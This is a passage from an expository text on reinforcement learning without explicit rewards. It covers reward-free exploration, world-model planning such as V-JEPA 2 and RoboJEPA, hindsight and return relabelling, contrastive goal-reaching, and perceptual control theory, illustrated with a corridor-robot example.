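After enough random walking in the corridor, the robot has a table of six moves, two for each of cells 2, 3 and 4. If it is in cell 3 and somebody asks it to go to cell 5, it can use the table to work out where each pair of moves leads before it moves: left-left ends in cell 1, left-right and right-left end in cell 3, and right-right ends in cell 5. To reach cell 2, it needs only one move left. Neither request requires more practice, whereas a robot that had learned only values for reaching the charger would have to learn new ones for cell 2. Rats that have wandered through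 a maze without reward seem able to do something similar once food appears.

Planners for real robots usually carry out only the first action of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this *model-predictive control*. It limits the effect of small errors in the model, because the next plan starts from where the robot actually is.

### What it costs not to know the reward

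Random walking is enough for a short corridor, but not for every environment. If reaching a place takes twenty correct moves in a row and each wrong move sends the robot back to the start, a robot that picks each move by flipping a coin will need about a million attempts. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much experience an agent needs if it explores deliberately without knowing its later task.

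The problem has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and records what happens, but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to calculate a good policy from its records, without acting any further.

With high probability, the records the algorithm collects are good enough to find, for *every* reward function, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. This holds even if an adversary looks at the records and then designs rewards to expose gaps in them.

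Exploring without a reward takes more experience. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, an agent given its reward from the start needs roughly SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues proved that a reward-free explorer needs at least about S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. Their algorithm matches this bound except for extra factors of H, which later algorithms reduced.

The extra factor of S arises because an agent that doesn't yet know its reward needs the probability of every possible next state for each action, since a later reward might depend on any of them. If the agent already knows its reward, it needs only one average for each action, the expected value of the next state.

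Collecting S times as much experience would be impractical in most real environments, but an agent needs that much to prepare for every possible reward. The proof of this uses exponentially many possible rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for agents that will face only N different rewards, which replaces the extra factor of S with the logarithm of N. For a household robot with a thousand possible chores, that logarithm is about 7. The title of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) makes a more optimistic claim for *linear* Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on known features.

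The name "reward-free" is slightly misleading, because these agents still maximise rewards during exploration, though none come from outside. For each state and time step, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since they hardly affect any return. Finally, it picks among the policies at random and records where they lead. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls its equivalent of this made-up reward an "exploration-driven reward function".

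### Storing consequences for the long run

Searching through imagined futures for each new goal can be slow. An agent can instead work out in advance how often it will visit each state in the long run, then combine those frequencies with whatever reward it is given.

For a robot in cell 4 of the corridor that flips a coin at every step, the discounted expected number of arrivals is about 0.67 for the charger and 0.17 for the hot plate. Its value for any pair of rewards is then

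V(4) = 0.67 · r(charger) + 0.17 · r(hot plate).

With the original rewards of +1 and −1, this gives 0.5, the same value as before. If somebody swaps the rewards, it gives −0.5 without the robot having to take another step.

*Successor features* extend the idea to environments with too many states to list. The designer or a network describes each state x by a few numbers, or features, φ(x), such as its temperature and brightness. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the discounted sum of features it expects after taking action a in state s. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(x) = w · φ(x), then Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a), so anyone who knows the weights can compute the action values immediately.

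But these figures hold for only one policy, and different rewards call for different policies, so the agent needs figures for many of them. *Forward-backward representations* learn such a family. Each policy has a label z, which is a vector, and two networks F and B learn to satisfy

F(s, a, z) · B(x) ≈ M_z(s, a, x),

where M_z(s, a, x) is the discounted number of future visits to x if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Multiplying by the reward of each state and adding up gives

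Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ B(x) r(x).

The sum on the right is a vector that summarises the entire reward function. The method uses this vector as the label z, and the policy with that label picks the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest. Given a new reward function, the agent calculates z from a sample of states and their rewards, then acts without searching or training further. If the approximation were exact, the policy would be optimal.

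This method still relies on maximisation. During training, it draws many labels and learns a policy for each that maximises an imaginary reward, instead of learning one policy for a single real reward.

It also depends heavily on its data, as Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. "Zero-shot" means that the agent has to do a new task without practising it. In a simulated maze, the forward-backward method predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies received little reward. Jeen then removed every leftward action from a dataset and tested whether the method could produce policies that reached two targets. After a million learning steps, the standard method reached neither, because it overestimated the values of actions it had never seen. A version that lowers the values of those actions reached both.

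This happens because, as in Q-learning, each update moves an estimate towards the value of whichever next action has the highest estimated value. If that action never occurs in the data, no observation will correct an overestimate. Jeen's cautious versions also did better than the original across a wider set of simulated tasks, and their advantage was larger when there was less data. Surprisingly, though, no method consistently beat its own starting performance after 250,000 further steps of practice in the environment.

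### LeCun's case for planning

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of replacing most reinforcement learning with world models and planning. He won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks for vision and is executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to Brown University (2026). In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) complained that reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials", whereas animals and people learn new tasks very quickly. He said they learn quickly because they understand how the world works and can reason and plan.

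He therefore wants machines to learn a world model by *self-supervision*, which means predicting one part of the data from another without labels or rewards. A planner then looks for actions whose predicted result meets an objective. Self-supervision clearly provides more information per step than a reward does, because a reward is one number and a predicted video frame consists of hundreds of thousands, even if many of them are redundant.

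But most of those numbers don't matter to a robot. LeCun (2026) objected that generative models have to predict every detail in the data, and proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, instead. An encoder converts each image into a *representation*, a compressed numerical description, and a predictor forecasts the representation of the next image. The encoder can then leave out details such as the position of each leaf on a tree. However, it could also make prediction trivially easy by giving the same output for every image, so training methods for JEPAs need some way to prevent this *collapse*.

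None of this removes the need to evaluate outcomes, and LeCun did not claim that it would. His lecture describes the behaviour of animals and humans as "driven by objectives (drives)". His original 2022 proposal included a hard-wired module that computes an "intrinsic cost" and a trainable critic that predicts future costs. The intrinsic cost is close to a reward with the sign changed, and the critic is close to a value function. LeCun objects mainly to using reward to learn how the world works, which the corridor suggests is unnecessary, and less to optimising a scalar.

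### Robots that plan towards a photograph

Assran, Bardes, LeCun and others at Meta tested part of this programme on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding patches of each clip and predicting their representations. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The videos included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards and no labels for tasks or success.

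To give the robot a goal, an experimenter shows it a photograph of the desired result. The planner minimises

E = ‖ predicted representation after T steps − representation of the photograph ‖,

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. It samples hundreds of action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest E, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan.

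The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They always moved the hand to the given position. Handling objects was harder, and success rates depended on the object. The planner picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts, compared with 15% for Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements. A planner that used a video-generating model instead of a JEPA never succeeded at that task and took four minutes per action, which supports LeCun's objection to predicting every detail. However, the video-based planner tried only a tenth as many action sequences per round, so the comparison of success rates isn't entirely fair.

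A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), used over a hundred times as much robot data, from 12 kinds of robot, and a predictor with 8 billion parameters instead of 300 million.

| | V-JEPA 2 | RoboJEPA, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | Under 62 hours | 6,692 hours |
| Photographs for pick-and-place | Three | One |
| Success at grasping | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
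| Success at pick-and-place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

The two experiments differed in too many ways for a direct comparison. The earlier one had only ten trials per task in each laboratory, so its figures are rough. The robot apparently did better at placing boxes than at grasping them, even though it can't place a box without grasping it first. Still, the number of photographs probably explains much of the drop in pick-and-place. Assran and colleagues gave the robot three pictures, showing the object in its grip, near its destination and in place, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. The newer robot was given only a picture of the final result and had to work out the stages itself.

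Zholus and colleagues also tested π₀.₅, which learned from demonstrations and follows written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts but failed every attempt at the lifting task, where RoboJEPA succeeded half the time. They suggested that π₀.₅ failed because the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. The experiments show that a robot can learn useful skills without a reward during training, but they don't show that planning is better than reinforcement learning, because none of the comparisons included a robot trained by reinforcement learning.

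### The evaluation at the moment of use

The quantity E above is a scalar evaluation that the planner minimises. It is not used to train the world model, and is used only when somebody supplies a photograph. These systems therefore support only the first of the three replacement claims, and only for training. A world model can also be used within reinforcement learning. Zholus and colleagues cite DayDreamer, a reinforcement learning system that used one to learn walking and object handling on physical robots.

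A small simulation illustrates what happens if no evaluation is ever added. Morini and Terna (2020, *A note on reinforcement learning to develop self-defined agents' behavior*) trained an agent only to make its actions agree with its guesses about their effects. It moved quickly towards some food but got stuck halfway, where its guesses and actions already agreed. It had set off in the right direction only because its untrained network happened to guess positions near the food. When Morini and Terna added the aim of cutting the distance to the food by a quarter at each step, the agent reached it.

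Supplying the evaluation late makes a robot more flexible, but someone still has to specify the evaluation. Sutton and colleagues warned in 1991 that finding the reference may be the hardest part of a tracking problem, and a goal photograph is a reference for the end of a task. Zholus and colleagues took their goal photographs by moving the robot through a preset motion and placing the object by hand. Similarly, a person who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen would have to tidy it first to photograph the goal. Assran and colleagues therefore suggested letting people state goals in words.

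### Errors, long tasks and the choice of experience

A planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates. Suppose 800 plans would all turn out equally well, but the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The plan that looks best will look about three standard deviations better than it is. The more plans the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one that works only in the model. Assran and colleagues limited each arm movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were too unlike the training data. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer from the picture which direction each command would move the arm.

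Better models can remove some of these failures. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, achieved 86.1% success on a set of arm-planning tasks, against 35.2% for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder that RoboJEPA uses. On the placing task, the success rates were 76.7% and 0%.

Long tasks are also difficult because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors build up, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. A value function avoids much of this search because it already accounts for rewards many steps away, whereas distance to a photograph does not. In one of RoboJEPA's simulated tests, the arm had to take a detour around a kitchen appliance to reach its target. When training covered only two imagined steps, larger models often did worse than smaller ones. With ten-step training, performance improved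 reliably with computing power, although with models below 300 million parameters the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

More computing power may not be enough for harder tasks. Zholus and colleagues estimated that their models were already close to the lowest error achievable with their data, and concluded that further progress would probably require more varied experience. One way to collect it is to give the agent a bonus for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, as in the curiosity methods described in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025).

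For V-JEPA 2, human operators chose the actions. They steered the arm by remote control for the 62 hours of recordings, mostly making it do things that people want robot arms to do. An arm that moved at random for 62 hours would rarely have picked up a cup, so a model trained on those recordings would have had little chance to learn what happens when an arm picks one up.

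## Learning from outcomes relabelled as goals

Several methods treat whatever outcome was reached as if it had been the goal. A robot arm that misses its target, or even moves at random, then provides a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

Suppose the corridor robot should reach the charger in cell 5 but walks 3, 2, 1 instead. As an attempt to reach the charger, this shows only that going left twice doesn't work. But the same two moves are also correct answers to three other problems:

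| Robot's cell | Cell to reach | Moves remaining | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Left |

Nobody has to judge the episode to write this table. *Hindsight relabelling* means replacing the intended goal with one the agent actually reached. It works because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses, but not where they take it. The relabelled examples can train a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the desired outcome as an input and so can pursue a different goal each time.

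### Relabelling the reward

Relabelling does not necessarily remove the reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used it to make rewards easier to learn from. In the paper's example, a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but the player could also conclude that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

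Their agent estimates Q(s, a, g), the return it can expect from action a in state s when its goal is g. Each step earns 0 if it achieves the goal and −1 if it doesn't. After each episode, the agent stores every step twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal it reached in that episode, and recalculates the reward for the second copy. In the corridor, the path 3, 2, 1 earns −1 and −1 if the goal is cell 5, but −1 and 0 if the goal is cell 1. An algorithm such as Q-learning then trains on both versions. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay*, a 2026 paper, likewise says that the new goal gives the agent a reward signal it would otherwise have missed.

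The benefit of relabelling can be large. In one test, the state was a row of bits, each action flipped one bit, and the agent had to produce a randomly chosen pattern. A standard deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) solved this for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, it solved it for 50 bits, or about a quadrillion patterns, almost none of which it could have visited.

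Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and pick up and place a box. The standard algorithm solved none of these tasks, while the version with relabelling solved all three almost perfectly. For the pick-and-place task, they had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, although they later found a way to avoid this. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five.

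Surprisingly, rewards based on the distance between the object and its target made performance worse. The arm solved none of the tasks with any of the distance-based rewards tested, with or without relabelling. Such a reward penalises an arm for pushing a box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. This is a good argument for simple goals over hand-made scores, but the simple goal is still an evaluation, because the designers had to decide that only the object's position mattered and how close it had to be to the target.

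### Imitating whatever worked for another goal

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the reward from the training procedure altogether. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Relabelling supplies such answers, so their network simply learns to imitate them. It receives the current state s, a goal g and the number of steps remaining h, and training makes the recorded action a more probable by maximising

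Σ log π(a | s, g, h).

The agent picks a goal, acts, relabels the episode, trains on all the episodes so far and repeats. It doesn't estimate values or calculate rewards.

Imitating failures can produce success if the episodes are sorted by where they led. If a robot in the corridor flips a coin at each step, imitating all of its moves would only produce another robot that moves at random. But every episode that got from cell 3 to cell 5 in two moves began with a move to the right, so a network that learns which moves preceded each outcome will go right from cell 3 when asked for cell 5.

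The right move also depends on how many steps remain. The path 3, 4, 3, 2 shows how to get from cell 3 to cell 2 in three moves, starting with a move to the right. That first move is correct for a robot that has to be in cell 2 after exactly three moves, but wasteful for one that should get there as soon as possible. The method counts only whether the agent is at the goal when time runs out, so it gives no credit for speed and may favour a long, reliable route over a short, risky one.

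Relabelling one 50-step episode yields 1,275 examples, of which 50 have a goal one step away and only one has a goal 50 steps away. Histograms in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) show this imbalance in three simulated environments. The agent therefore practises nearby goals much more than distant ones, although people usually want help with the distant ones.

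Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that maximises the imitation objective also has the best possible chance of reaching its goals if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The data must include every action in every situation, but they can come from a policy that is bad at reaching goals.

### Asking for a return

A return is also an outcome, so an agent can relabel the return it got as a goal. Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote in 2004 that there was in general no way to turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, because a reward indicates how well an agent did but not what it should have done. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed to get around this by making the reward an input. The network receives a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and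 outputs an action.

With the original rewards and no discounting, the robot learns from the path 3, 2, 1 to go left from cell 3 when asked for −1 in two moves, and from the path 3, 4, 5 to go right when asked for +1 in two moves. Training on the bad episode does no harm, because nobody will ask the robot for −1. Like goal relabelling, the method gets many examples from each run. Schmidhuber calculated that a trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million.

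*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm. The algorithm keeps a few hundred of the episodes with the highest returns, trains the network on them, and then commands returns between the average of its best episodes and one standard deviation above that average. Some of the new episodes do better than the old ones and replace them. The network only learns to match actions to commands. The maximisation happens in the choice of data and commands, because the algorithm discards poor episodes and keeps commanding higher returns.

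Srivastava and colleagues compared the new method with a deep Q-network and with a policy-gradient method that also learns values. Both older methods did better on a simulated Moon landing with frequent rewards. The new method beat both in a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. It also beat both on the landing task when the agent received the whole return at the end, even though each sequence of actions still earned the same total. They sensibly concluded that a benchmark's reward may favour the methods that researchers developed alongside it.

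*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to existing records. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the next action from a sequence that lists the return still to come, the state and the action at each step. The user of the trained model chooses what return to request. If the user requests 10 and the first action earns 3, the next request is for 7.

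In a small demonstration, a network trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when given the highest possible return as its target. On nine datasets recorded from simulated walking and running robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning, a cautious version of Q-learning for recorded data, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. Results on four Atari games were mixed. The Decision Transformer scored higher than conservative Q-learning on Breakout (267.5 against 211.1) but far lower on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2).

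Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10% of the data. On three datasets from mediocre robots, this method scored 42.9, 65.9 and 78.8, while the Decision Transformer scored 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0. With enough recordings, much of the Decision Transformer's advantage over plain imitation may therefore come from copying the better episodes. However, it is hard to choose the right percentage without testing the resulting policies.

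| Method | Network's input | Network's output | Use of reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight experience replay | State, action, goal | Expected return | Recalculated for each new goal |
| Goal-conditioned supervised learning | State, goal, steps remaining | Action | None |
| Upside-down reinforcement learning | State, desired return, time allowed | Action | Added up to form the command |
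| Decision Transformer | Recent states and actions, desired returns | Action | Added up to form the request |

Of the three methods, only goal-conditioned supervised learning trains without a reward. It is otherwise so similar to the two return-based methods that *RvS* (2021) puts goals and returns into a single framework, in which a network learns to choose actions given a state and a desired outcome.

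### When luck decides the outcome

Learning from outcomes in this way can go badly wrong when the outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 1, so an agent that wants a high expected return should choose the safe action.

Now suppose the agent has a record of 1,000 choices, half of them safe. The 500 safe choices each returned 6, while the 500 gambles returned 10 about 50 times and nothing about 450 times. If somebody asks for the highest return, 10, the agent looks for the choice that preceded it, which was always the gamble. It therefore gambles every time and averages 1, when the safe choice would have given it 6.

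More data would not help, because the agent has learned the right answer to the wrong question. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to write the policy that such training produces as

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) · P(R | s, a) / P(R | s),

where R is the requested return and β(a | s) is how often the data contain action a in state s. For the gamble and a request for 10, this gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The formula favours actions that are common among successes. A value function instead averages over everything that followed each action, including the 450 gambles that paid nothing, and so gives the gamble a value of 1 and the safe action a value of 6.

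Asking for 6 would solve this problem, but somebody would first have to know that 6 was the best achievable average. In other cases no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every return is either 0 or 1. Suppose a good action returns 1 with a probability of 90% but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad one returns 1 with a probability of 10% and makes up the other 90%. Good actions that returned 1 then make up 9% of all choices, and so do bad actions that returned 1, so an agent asked for 1 picks each action half the time. It averages 0.5, whereas always picking the good action would average 0.9.

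Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the method works under three conditions:

- *Coverage.* From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes earned the requested return.
- *Near-determinism.* For each action in each state, the reward and the next state are almost always the same. The probability of anything else is at most ε.
- *Consistency.* The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

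If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, then

requested return − actual average return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H².

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the agent falls short of the requested return by at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a hundred earned the requested return, the limit rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, so an agent with unlimited data will act optimally when asked for the best achievable return.

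### When no episode went all the way

Real agents have limited data, and coverage is hard to achieve even when nothing is random. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic example in which the number of episodes needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For 20 steps, this is about ten billion episodes. The number is so large because the agent must have observed a complete good episode, and a policy that usually behaves badly hardly ever produces one.

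Value-based methods avoid this because they can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose the corridor robot has recorded just two paths, 3-4-3-2-1 and 4-5. Temporal-difference learning gives cell 4 a high value because the second path leads from there to the charger in cell 5. It then passes some of this value back to cell 3, because the first path includes a move from 3 to 4. Imitation with relabelled goals has no example of how to reach the charger from cell 3, because neither path goes from cell 3 to cell 5. A neural network might generalise correctly from similar cases, but the training objective doesn't require this.

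Joining episodes like this is called *trajectory stitching*. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return-conditioned imitation can fail at it even with infinite data, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the central limitation of the approach. The shortest paths that Chen and colleagues obtained from random walks don't contradict this, since a random walk on a small graph will often include a short path. Hindsight experience replay is less prone to this failure because it still learns values.

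The same weakness appeared in experiments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues placed a goal inside a ring of penalties and recorded a point moving at random. Even when the point reached the goal, it usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so few episodes had a positive return, and the imitators never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal. Value-based methods outperformed the imitators on most standard benchmark datasets, most clearly when a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. The imitators did better with only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen, but lost that advantage with 5,000 expert demonstrations. They therefore seem best suited to predictable tasks for which a few good recordings already exist.

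### Examples of success

A single goal state is often too specific. For example, someone who wants a robot to open a drawer doesn't care exactly where its elbow ends up. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) instead lets the user provide a collection of successful final states. The user doesn't need to know how to achieve them, and could even find pictures of them on the internet.

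Their method trains a *classifier*, a network that outputs a number C(s, a) between 0 and 1, to distinguish actions that lead to success at some later time from randomly chosen ones. The agent has examples of success but none of the actions that led to it, so the method uses *recursive classification*. Training moves the output for success examples towards 1, and the output for any other step towards a target that depends on the classifier's own prediction for the next step. Evidence of success therefore spreads backwards to earlier steps, as value does in temporal-difference learning.

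The relevant quantity is the ratio q = C / (1 − C), which estimates the discounted probability of success in the future. It satisfies

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · average of q(s′, a′),

where the average is over the possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. This is a Bellman equation with the probability of success in place of the reward. For example, suppose the charger is the only successful state and the robot stays there once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 at the charger, 0.9 for a move right from cell 4, and 0.81 for a move right from cell 3.

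Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this procedure is equivalent to maximising the reward (1 − γ) · p(success | s) when the estimates are stored in a table. The agent never receives that reward and has no formula for it, and the designer does not have to write one down.

But the examples alone don't determine that reward. If a person usually puts things away at eye level, most of the examples will show objects on high shelves. A robot that works near the floor might conclude that high shelves are better, when they are only easier for people to reach. The agent therefore has to assume something about how often the person visited each place. Eysenbach and colleagues also derived a cautious version that assumes the worst about these frequencies, so it favours reaching many of the examples instead of just the easiest ones.

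Given 200 success examples for each of seven simulated manipulation tasks, the new method did better on all seven than methods that first learned a reward from the same examples and then maximised it. Only the new method made any progress at hammering a nail or picking an object out of a bin. In another test, it learned from camera images to reach for objects whose size varied, so the robot could not just reproduce a picture it had been given. But it struggled with image-based versions of the harder tasks.

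### Contrastive goal-reaching

Goal-reaching can also start from the question of which states tend to follow an action. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* trains a network to answer it by comparing real futures with unrelated ones. One encoder turns a state and action into a vector, another turns a possible goal into a vector, and their product is a score f(s, a, g). For each recorded action, training uses a state g⁺ that came later in the same episode and a state g⁻ picked at random from the data. In its simplest form, the loss is

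L = − log σ( f(s, a, g⁺) ) − log( 1 − σ( f(s, a, g⁻) ) ),

where σ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when real futures get high scores and random states get low ones. If the network minimises it perfectly,

f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ),

where p(g | s, a) is how often g follows the action, with later visits counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is in general. A state that makes up 20% of an action's future but only 5% of the data gets a score of log 4, or about 1.39.

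The policy then learns to pick the action with the highest score for its goal. Since p(g) is the same for every action, this is the action most likely to lead to the goal under the behaviour that produced the data. If one action leads there 60% of the time and another 10%, the policy chooses the first, regardless of how often each appears in the data. An imitator would instead copy each action in proportion to the number of times it led to the goal.

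Earlier goal-reaching agents usually practised on a range of goals, including easy ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) had a contrastive agent pursue a single difficult goal in every episode. In one simulated task, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push a block, and finally to pick the block up and place it. These skills began to appear before the agent had ever put the block in the right place. Nobody gave it rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Liu and colleagues had no clear theoretical explanation for why the agent explored so well.

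Deeper networks can improve the results. Reinforcement learning researchers had mostly used networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers and reported that depth improved performance twofold to fiftyfold on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. A simulated humanoid threw itself towards its target when its network had four layers, but walked upright with 16. These agents also received no rewards or demonstrations. The results make it less likely that reward-free training works only on toy problems, although the tasks were simulated and every agent still had a goal.

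### Whether the reward has gone

A goal is an evaluation, and it is easy to rewrite as a reward. Ghosh and colleagues defined a reward of 1 if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of success. They described their method as a reinforcement learning algorithm, even though its training procedure doesn't use a reward.

The difference is still more than verbal, because an agent may not have learned from the reward that fits its behaviour. In goal-conditioned supervised learning, no part of the program estimates a return or scores an action. This method is good evidence that an agent can learn to reach goals without a scalar evaluation during training, at least in predictable environments. The contrastive agent and the one that learns from success examples are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, since both choose actions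 that maximise an estimated number. Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer still need a reward, because without one there would be no return to ask for.

Relabelling still has advantages. An agent that never reaches its intended goal gets no useful information from a reward for reaching it, but can learn from every relabelled episode. One network can serve many goals, and a person who can show what success looks like doesn't have to invent a score for each partial step. Asking for an outcome can also express preferences that a single reward cannot. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the requested return can contain several numbers, one for each objective. A user could ask for 4 on each of two objectives when the alternatives are 10 on either one and 0 on the other, a compromise that no weighted sum of the scores would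 select. The warning about chance applies to these requests too.

Describing a task by its final state also leaves out a lot. If the goal is only a box's position, an arm that breaks a glass on the way succeeds as fully as one that doesn't. A designer can include the glass in the goal, but a final state can't show how much energy the arm used or whether it frightened someone. Rewards can penalise such things as they happen.

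Some tasks also have no final state. A robot that has to keep its battery between 20% and 80% hasn't finished when the charge reaches 50%, because the battery will keep draining.

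## Keeping sensed variables at preferred values

Heating a room has no final state either, because the room keeps losing heat. A thermostat therefore keeps comparing the temperature it senses with a *set point*, the chosen temperature, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Engineers call this *negative feedback* because the response opposes the error.

An ordinary thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. A finer controller responds in proportion to the error, so that every minute the temperature changes by

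k · (set point − temperature),

where k is the *gain*. With a set point of 20 °C and a gain of 0.5, a room at 16 °C warms to 18, then 19, then 19.5 °C. If somebody opens a window that cools the room by 1 °C per minute, the temperature settles at 18 °C, where the heater adds as much warmth as the window lets out. A controller that also responds to the sum of past errors can remove the remaining 2 °C. The controller needs no model of the room and no information about the window, but it does need a suitable gain. With a gain of 2.5, the same room would go from 16 to 26, then to 11, then to 33.5 °C.

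This system's evaluation consists of the set point and the direction of the response. The controller does not receive a reward, estimate a return or maximise anything. It also does not learn, so a theory of behaviour built from such loops has to explain how they could produce complicated behaviour and how they could improve.

### Stacked loops

William Powers's *perceptual control theory*, set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), holds that organisms control what they perceive rather than what they do. A driver staying in the middle of a lane steers differently on every trip, because the wind and road surface differ, but keeps the same view of the lane. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) contrasts the theory with mainstream control engineering, which usually regulates a system's outputs in a single loop and relies on a model of the system's dynamics.

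Powers stacked the loops so that the output of one is the set point of the loop below. If the car is too far left, the top loop sets a target steering angle. The next loop compares this with the actual angle and sets target arm positions, and loops further down adjust the muscles. The top loop therefore doesn't need to specify muscle movements, and the lower loops compensate for a stiff steering wheel or a tired arm.

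The highest set points can't come from a higher loop. Powers proposed that organisms inherit set points for a few vital variables, such as body temperature. When errors in these variables persist, a process he called *reorganisation* makes random changes to the loops. It keeps changing them in the same direction while the error shrinks and switches to a new random direction when the error grows.

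Suppose somebody wires the heating controller the wrong way round, with a gain of −0.5. A room at 16 °C then cools to 14 °C, and then to 11 °C. Reorganisation might first change the gain to −0.8, which makes the error grow faster, and then change it again. Once the gain is positive and not too large, the error shrinks and the changes stop.

Reorganisation learns from consequences without an outside reward, but it is close to reinforcement learning. If the system adds up its errors, the total is a single number to reduce. The reaching arm that varied six settings at random and kept what scored well learned in much the same way. The main difference is that reorganisation stops when the error is small enough instead of searching for the best settings. Random changes also improve a system with many settings slowly, since most changes make it worse.

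### A controller that plays video games

*High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021) compared a perceptual controller with published reinforcement learning results on Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and in Pong, the player tries to get the ball past an opponent.

The controller had four levels. The top level kept the distance between paddle and ball at zero. Its error set the direction in which the paddle should move, and the levels below turned this into a movement and then into button presses. Every gain was 1, and the same controller played both games without any training.

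| System | Best score in Breakout | Best score in Pong | Training frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual controller | 862 | 18 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 401 | 21 | 10 million |
| DreamerV2, which learns a world model | 312 | 21 | 200 million |
| Random play | 2 | −20 | 0 |

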